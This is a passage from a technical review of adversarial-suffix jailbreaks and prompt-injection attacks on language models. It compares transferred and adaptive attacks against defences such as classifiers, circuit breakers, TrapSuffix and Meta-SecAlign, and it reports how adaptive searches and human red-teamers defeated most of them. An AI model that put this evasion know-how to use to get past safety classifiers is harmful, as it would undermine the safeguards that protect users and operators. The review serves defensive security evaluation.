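DeltaGuard had a large advantage in this test. Adiletta and colleagues trained it on 80% of the data from their own attack and tested it on the other 20%, so the same algorithm produced the training and test suffixes. They optimised the third group of suffixes to fool Prompt Guard 2, but did not optimise any to fool DeltaGuard. The comparison also includes only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones DeltaGuard would flag.

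The most useful test of DeltaGuard against transferred attacks would use suffixes optimised on a different chat model. All of its examples came from suffixes optimised on the model it was protecting, and a suffix from another model might leave a different pattern. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's method of scaling down a suffix's influence also lacks a test against adaptive attacks.

Only some activation detectors withstand an attacker who targets them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed completely. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) reports that a learned monitor on small models held up against suffixes re-optimised to evade it, but a training-based defence in the same study did not.

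### Training on attacks

The most direct way to prepare a classifier for adversarial suffixes is to include some in its training data. Optimising thousands of suffixes took too much computation in 2023, so Kim and colleagues instead used random strings to train Adversarial Prompt Shield, a classifier with only 66 million parameters.

They also trained a version without the random strings, which lets readers calculate what the strings contributed. The figures below are the shares of otherwise successful prompts that each version blocked.

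| Chat model and prompt | Trained without random strings | Trained with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, optimised suffix | 26% | 56% |
| Guanaco, optimised suffix | 29% | 60% |
| Falcon, optimised suffix | 42% | 68% |
| Falcon, request alone | 84% | 64% |

Kim and colleagues optimised all the suffixes on the chat models and none on the classifier itself, so every suffix attack on the classifier was transferred. Training on random noise clearly helped against these attacks, but the last row shows that it also made the classifier noticeably worse at catching plain harmful requests, which take no skill to send. Most of that loss does not show in the classifier's average F1 score across seven ordinary test sets, which fell only from 77.1% to 75.0%.

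Training on real optimised attacks has a different problem, which is that new attacks can still succeed. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes an add-on that marks untrusted text in a prompt so that the model won't follow instructions hidden there. Without the add-on, GCG succeeded on all 50 test items. When the researchers trained the add-on on a stored collection of GCG attacks, attacks from one round of training rarely worked on the next. But the success rate of new attacks fell only to 28% at its lowest and then rose again, because the model was learning to block the attacks in the collection and not later ones.

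The researchers then replaced the stored attacks with a continuous attacker, which adjusts embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens and is fast enough to produce a new attack at every training step. After this training, GCG succeeded on about 18% of items (9 of 50), and the model lost little usefulness. The items on which GCG succeeded still changed as training went on, and only two were the same at both of the points compared. An attacker who can repeat the search on the current version of the model may therefore do better than 18%.

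Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations during fine-tuning, in ways meant to produce unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Protecting more of the prompt can make the defence much more effective. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the defence protected only the last token of the suffix, and 26% when it protected the last 20. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

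Circuit breakers also work on activations. They train the model to redirect internal states that resemble those behind harmful answers, so that it refuses or produces incoherent text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that adding latent adversarial training to circuit breakers made little difference overall but tended to improve resistance to some attacks on the input. Huang and colleagues' test is still the clearest comparison of transferred and direct attacks on circuit breakers. The best transferred prompt worked ten times as often as ordinary GCG run directly on the defended model, so a developer who had tested only with direct GCG would have missed most of the risk.

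*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested another change to the model against both transferred attacks and attacks optimised on the altered model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features, which loses some detail. Inserting autoencoders into six models cut the median success rate of GCG from 55% to 19%, even though the researchers optimised the suffixes against the altered models. The defence therefore still has some effect when the attacker knows about it. Suffixes from unaltered models also transferred poorly to altered ones, and noticeably less well than suffixes transferred in the opposite direction.

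Speech recognition is a useful comparison because its developers also fine-tune private systems from public models. According to *TransferBreaker* (2026), attacks made on the public model gave undefended private versions word error rates of 84% to 110%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert extra words.) Standard adversarial training reduced the average error to 42.8%, and a method aimed at transferred attacks reduced it to 27.8%. When the attacker adapted to the defences, the errors rose to 45.0% and 43.1% respectively. The new method lost nearly all of its 15-point advantage, but both methods were still much better than no defence.

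### Does keeping a safeguard private help?

If a company keeps a safeguard's weights, written policy or even just its threshold private, an attacker has to optimise against a guess. This may achieve little when the company built its model from a public one and the attacker uses that public model as the guess. In the speech results, fine-tuning did not change the private models enough to stop the attacks.

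McKenzie and colleagues' test of a safeguard pipeline comes closest to measuring how much restricting access helps. Their attack developed mainly on a stand-in succeeded about half as often as the one that kept querying the pipeline. The two attacks differed in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much it helps to limit queries as well as hide the weights.

TrapSuffix tests a smaller secret in a more controlled way. Du and colleagues varied the share of trap tokens the attacker knew from 20% to 100%. GCG failed on all 25 requests at every level, so the secret made no visible difference to blocking, but it did affect tracing. When the attacker knew 20% of the tokens, 64% of the optimised suffixes contained at least one trap token. When the attacker knew all of them, none did. If the list leaked, the company would be unable to trace a successful attack.

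Hiding a perplexity filter's threshold probably helps less, because an attacker can build a suffix that passes a stricter threshold than the company is likely to use. Secrecy also can't make up for a weak safeguard. Nearly all of Kim and colleagues' prompts got past OpenAI's Moderation API, even though it is closed.

None of these studies tests the same safeguard model with both public and private weights. Researchers could do this straightforwardly by training a safeguard, giving its weights to only one of two groups of attackers, and setting both groups the same requests and computing budget. Keeping the weights private does not directly harm users, though it limits outside testing.

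### Does combining different safeguards help?

If two safeguards come from different pretrained models, a suffix that fools one may be less likely to fool the other. Du and colleagues' comparison of defences provides some indirect evidence. They ran the same 1,500 attempts with each of several safeguards checking the prompts:

| Safeguard | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 800 (53%) |
| Llama Guard | 389 (26%) |
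| WildGuard | 6 (0.4%) |
| GuardReasoner | 5 (0.3%) |

A system with WildGuard would allow at most 6 successes out of 389 even without Llama Guard, so adding Llama Guard could remove at most 6. In this test, having one good safeguard mattered far more than having two different ones. The attacks were not optimised against any of the three safeguards, so an adaptive attacker would probably get more past each of them.

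The few remaining misses seem to overlap. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, developed by separate teams, each missed four AutoDAN attempts on Llama 3 and one of Yang and colleagues' attacks on Vicuna. They missed the same number of AutoDAN attempts when checking the answers instead of the prompts. The two classifiers may share a weakness, but a few of the requests may also have been borderline, or the judge may have counted some harmless answers as harmful.

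Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide better evidence for using diverse safeguards. A probe on the chat model's activations complemented an external classifier better than a second external classifier did. However, the probe and the external classifier differed in the kind of input they used as well as in ancestry. None of these studies compares related safeguards with an equally accurate unrelated pair on the same transferred suffixes, so they don't measure how much different ancestry helps by itself.

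Combining safeguards can also increase false alarms. If two safeguards each flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the system blocks anything that either one flags, it will block up to 2% of harmless prompts. To get back to 1%, the company would have to make one or both safeguards less sensitive, losing some of the protection gained by combining them.

### The defences side by side

The success rates in this table come from different models, requests and judges, so they are more useful for seeing the effect of each defence than for comparing defences.

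| Defence | How it works | Attacks not adapted to it | Cost to ordinary users | Attacks optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting perplexity filter | Blocks text with very rare token pairs | GCG falls from 28% to 1%; readable attacks change little | Rejects 0.3% of English test requests, but 69% in Finnish | GCG reaches 24%, the template attack 82% |
| TrapSuffix | Steers suffix searches towards traps | Suffixes from the original model fall to 0% | Up to 4 points lower on knowledge and reasoning tests | GCG fails on all 25 requests; stronger attacks not adapted |
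| DeltaGuard | Compares changes in refusal-related activations with known attacks | Benign scores of 7% or less for harmful prompts | False alarms missing from the main comparison | Attacks targeted Prompt Guard 2 instead |
| Classifier trained on random strings | Learns to ignore added noise | Blocks 56% to 68% of suffix prompts | F1 about 2 points lower, and more plain harmful requests missed | Attacks targeted only the chat models |
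| Training with a continuous attacker | Creates a fresh attack at every step | No separate figure | Small loss of usefulness | GCG falls from 100% to about 18% |
| Circuit breakers | Redirect activations linked to harmful answers | Best transferred prompt works on 25% of requests | No figure in these studies | Ordinary GCG works on 2.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few features | Suffixes from unaltered models weaken | No figure in these studies | Median GCG success falls from 55% to 19% |
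| Private safeguard | Forces the attacker to use a stand-in | 33% in one pipeline | None directly, but less outside testing | 71% with repeated queries to the same pipeline |
| Different safeguards combined | An attack has to pass all of them | Depends mostly on the best one | False alarms add up | Joint optimisation has defeated a chat model and a detector together |

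## What does a low transfer rate prove about a defence?

A low transfer rate shows that suffixes made on other models rarely get past a defence. Weak defences can also have low transfer rates, so it takes separate evidence to show that a defence is robust, meaning that other attacks would fail too.

### Why the rate is a lower bound

Let *A* be every attack that the rules of a test allow, such as any suffix of up to 20 tokens, and let *T* be the transferred suffixes that the researchers actually try. Write *s*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *x*, and 0 if it fails. For *n* requests,

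$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a\in T}s(x,a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a\in A}s(x,a)$$

The left side is the share of requests on which at least one transferred suffix works, and the right side is the share on which at least one permitted attack would work. Since *T* is part of *A*, the left side can't exceed the right, but it can be far smaller. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

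A direct attack also gives only a lower bound on the number of vulnerable requests. Suppose transferred suffixes succeed on 5 of 100 requests and a direct attack succeeds on 40, with 3 requests in common. Then at least 42 of the requests are vulnerable, and a better attack might find more.

A low transfer rate is strong evidence that a defence is robust only if weak defences rarely have one. Suppose half of all new defences are robust, and 95% of the robust ones and 80% of the weak ones have a transfer rate below 5%. A rate below 5% then raises the chance that a defence is robust from 50% to only 54%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80). If a strong adaptive attack still left 95% of robust defences with a rate below 5%, but only 10% of weak ones, a rate that low under that attack would raise the chance to 90%.

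### How a weak defence can look strong

A developer can stop attacks from transferring by changing the model, even if just as many attacks work on the new version. Suppose 1,000 of a million candidate suffixes work on a chat model. The developer retrains it, and a different 1,000 now work. Every suffix made on the old version fails, so the transfer rate is zero, but a new search has as many working suffixes to find as before. Chang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when a new pretraining run changed which prompts worked. TrapSuffix's adapted models resisted every suffix made on the originals, but that result alone doesn't rule out that the adaptation only changed which suffixes work.

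A defence can also disrupt the attacker's search while leaving the weakness in place. Athalye and colleagues found this in image classifiers and called the cause obfuscated gradients. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 52 to 53 has no effect because both round to 50, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to guide the search. Changing the pixel to 56, which rounds to 60, might still flip the label.

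The researchers identified three forms of the problem and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. The attacker runs the image through the rounding step as usual, but computes the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
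- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, which make the gradient too small or too large to use. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing their accuracy on attacked images to between 0% and 9%, and defeated the seventh partially. One of the other two defences, which trained the model on fresh attacks throughout, kept 47% accuracy.

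This precedent concerns failed direct attacks more than failed transfer. Attacks that don't use the defended model's gradients, including transferred ones, often do better against these defences than direct attacks do. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats that pattern as a strong indication of obfuscated gradients. Comparing the two kinds of attack is therefore more informative than running either alone:

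| | Direct attacks mostly fail | Direct attacks often succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Transferred attacks mostly fail** | The defence is robust, or both attacks were too weak | The defence is weak, but these suffixes don't exploit it |
| **Transferred attacks often succeed** | The defence is weak, and the direct search was poor | The defence is weak against both |

Huang and colleagues' results on circuit breakers belong in the bottom-left cell because their best transferred prompt did better than ordinary GCG run directly on the defended model. This doesn't prove that circuit breakers obfuscate gradients, since GCG may have been the weaker attack.

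Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random guessing that finds attacks the gradient search missed. But a defence that shows none of these signs may still have the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

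In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradient searches, reinforcement learning, searches in which a language model proposes and revises attacks, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

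Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The researchers tested eight of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The "fixed attack" below is a standard template that comes with the benchmark and was not adapted to the defences. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
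|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the agent should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
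| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | A model trained to ignore planted instructions | 5% | 96% | 73% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. PIGuard was the most resistant defence in the table, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so part of its resistance may come from blocking too much. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2%, close to the 5% that Nasr and colleagues measured with the fixed attack.

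When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini instead, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time with every defence and with none, so these results can't show what the defences contributed. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended agent and between 47% and 81% on the defended ones. A transfer test also needs to include the undefended model, because a suffix that fails there can't show whether a defence works.

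The other four defences did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, let through 98% of attacks from reinforcement learning and 96% from the gradient search. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, failed in every case tested. Circuit breakers failed on every HarmBench request. That result is not directly comparable with the 25% for Huang and colleagues' best transferred prompt, because the reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts per request and received feedback from the defended model. But it does show that a transfer rate can be far lower than a determined attacker's success rate.

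The fourth defence, Data Sentinel, hides a secret word in a test prompt and flags any input that stops a model from repeating it. Its developers had already tested it against attacks adapted to it and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless evaded it and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. An attack described as "adaptive" is therefore not necessarily strong.

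Human attackers as a group did better still. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. But many people worked on each combination, and the search had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### When the algorithm transfers and the suffix doesn't

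Panfilov and colleagues also attacked Meta-SecAlign, but they transferred optimisers to it rather than suffixes. AI agents had developed the optimisers on Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma by trying to make those models produce random text. The researchers then ran the optimisers on Meta-SecAlign, which is built on Llama 3 and was not used to develop them.

The test used 50 harmless instructions. Each came with untrusted text containing a suffix, and the attack succeeded if the model printed a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best optimisers written by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on all 50. The best earlier method succeeded on 41 (82%) after automatic tuning. In the first version of the paper, the best earlier method reached 56%.

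Even the smaller gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The new optimisers succeeded on all nine instructions on which the tuned method failed. If the two were equally strong, the chance that all nine disagreements would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. The researchers reported the top performers from a larger group, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests.

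In the first version of their paper, Panfilov and colleagues wrote that attacks optimised on surrogate models "transfer directly to held-out models". The algorithm carried over, but each optimiser still computed gradients on Meta-SecAlign and searched for suffixes that worked there, so this is a rerun attack in the sense used here. In the later version, they state that their methods need gradient access to the target. Measuring transfer would have meant optimising suffixes on another model, such as the original Llama 3, and trying them unchanged on Meta-SecAlign.

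If anyone can download a defended model and rerun an attack algorithm on it, the model's developer can't dismiss the algorithm because it was developed on unrelated models. Panfilov and colleagues argue that surviving this kind of automated attack research should be the minimum for a credible claim of robustness.

### Attackers who can't adapt freely

That standard suits a model whose weights are public. Many attackers have only a chat window, and the company may suspend their accounts. The optimisers that broke Meta-SecAlign could use up to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The paper counts two operations per parameter for each token, so that limit is enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model about 70,000 times on 100 tokens of text. Few outsiders could send that many suspicious prompts without being noticed.

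They would also learn less from each one, because a reply that reveals only whether an attack worked provides at most one bit of feedback. Nasr and colleagues observe that such limited feedback essentially turns their search into random guessing, because the attacker can't tell which failures came close. In their tests, the search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so the 90% result against Model Armor may overstate what an ordinary customer could achieve. However, anyone can obtain the same scores from a detector with public weights.

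A simple model shows how bans change the attacker's prospects. Let *q* be the chance that a query succeeds, and *b* the chance that a failed query leads to a ban. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before the first ban is

$$P = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,b}$$

Suppose one failed query in 100 leads to a ban:

| Attack (invented figures) | Success per query | Success before the first ban |
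|---|---|---|
| New search with yes-or-no feedback | 0.1% | 9% |
| Suffixes that transfer poorly | 2% | 67% |
| Suffixes that transfer well | 30% | 98% |

For this attacker, the transfer rate matters much more than whether a white-box search could eventually succeed. The table shows that even a 2% transfer rate can be dangerous if the attacker has many different suffixes. The middle figure would be lower if most of the suffixes failed for the same reason.

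Defences that don't stop an adaptive attack may still increase the number of attempts it needs. With no defence, Nasr and colleagues' search took a median of 13 queries to find its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard, the search succeeded in 71% of cases and took a median of 46 queries in those cases, so it had succeeded in only about 36% of all cases within 46 queries. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on without MELON, compared with 0.4% with it.

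These human figures are noisy because people chose how much effort to put into each challenge. For example, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Prompt Guard in place (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), though it seems unlikely that the detector itself helped the attackers.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That protection is limited, because UK AISI's automated attack defeated deployed classifiers without access to their weights, though the accounts it used were exempt from bans.

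### Must some prompt always get through?

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. Its policy must block infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the longest blocked prompt would give a longer one that the policy should also block. He then considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

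Now suppose that for every *n*, a checker could prove such a statement about some prompt *x*. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and possible proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means that for large enough *n*, the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

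The inference from this result to jailbreaks is much less secure. The unprovable statement concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev also takes *x* from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so the argument doesn't produce a harmful prompt that gets through. A system that refuses every prompt has just one rule and no jailbreaks, so the general claim needs a further assumption, such as that the system must remain useful.

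Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. One of its two cases holds only because the statement about program length is false, and no reliable checker would prove a false statement anyway. Useful guardrails very probably have prompts that defeat them, but the experiments are better evidence for this than the proof.

Even if some prompt always gets through, a proof that it exists doesn't show how long it would take to find. Suppose an attacker can test 1,000 prompts a second. If one in 1,000 works, random guessing takes about a second on average, but if one in 10¹⁵ works, it takes about 32,000 years. Much of modern encryption depends on the same distinction, since the number that would unlock a message exists but would take too long to compute.

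Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding exploits. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails to block them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. His stated goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Frequent updates also make old attacks less reliable, so updating can lower transfer from one version to the next without making new attacks much harder to find. After each update, a developer following this advice should therefore replay the old attacks and also measure how hard it is to find a new one.

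### Which test bears on which attacker?

A company can choose its tests by asking what an attacker would have to work with.

| Attacker | Access and limits | Most relevant test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copying jailbreaks from the internet | A chat window and little skill | Replay published attacks, including those made against this product | Share of requests on which any of them works |
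| Someone who prepares attacks on open models | A few queries to the target before a ban | Transfer from several source models, including close relatives | Success within a realistic number of attempts |
| A persistent outsider | Many accounts, but only yes-or-no feedback | Adaptive black-box attack with monitoring switched on | Queries, flags, accounts and money per success |
| Anyone who has the weights | Unlimited private attempts | Several strong white-box attacks adapted to the defence | Success at different computing budgets |

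The categories can overlap, because a persistent outsider who publishes a working jailbreak makes it available to people with no skill. According to Vassilev, attackers who exploit a weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in others that share it. A company whose defence stops most amateurs therefore still needs to know how long an expert would take to break it and how quickly the company could respond.

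A high transfer rate is enough to reject a claim of robustness, provided that the attacks succeed because of the suffixes and not because the defence would have let the plain requests through anyway. If attackers who never optimised against the defence can often defeat it, attackers who do should succeed at least as often. High transfer also shows that keeping the weights private gives little protection against these attacks.

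A low transfer rate is evidence only that attacks from the tested source models, with the tested number of attempts, seldom work on the tested version of the defence. Even a test with no successes doesn't rule out attacks of a different kind. For a closed product with strict query limits, a low rate is useful evidence of safety against attackers who develop their attacks on other models. It is weak evidence of safety for an open-weight safeguard, because an attacker can download the safeguard and optimise against it directly.

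If an attack has not been tested on other systems, we can't say whether it transfers. Suffixes made by attacking one safeguard directly may work only on that safeguard, so a high white-box success rate is no evidence that other products are exposed. The developer of a closed product also can't assume that suffixes made on open models will fail on it when nobody has tried them.
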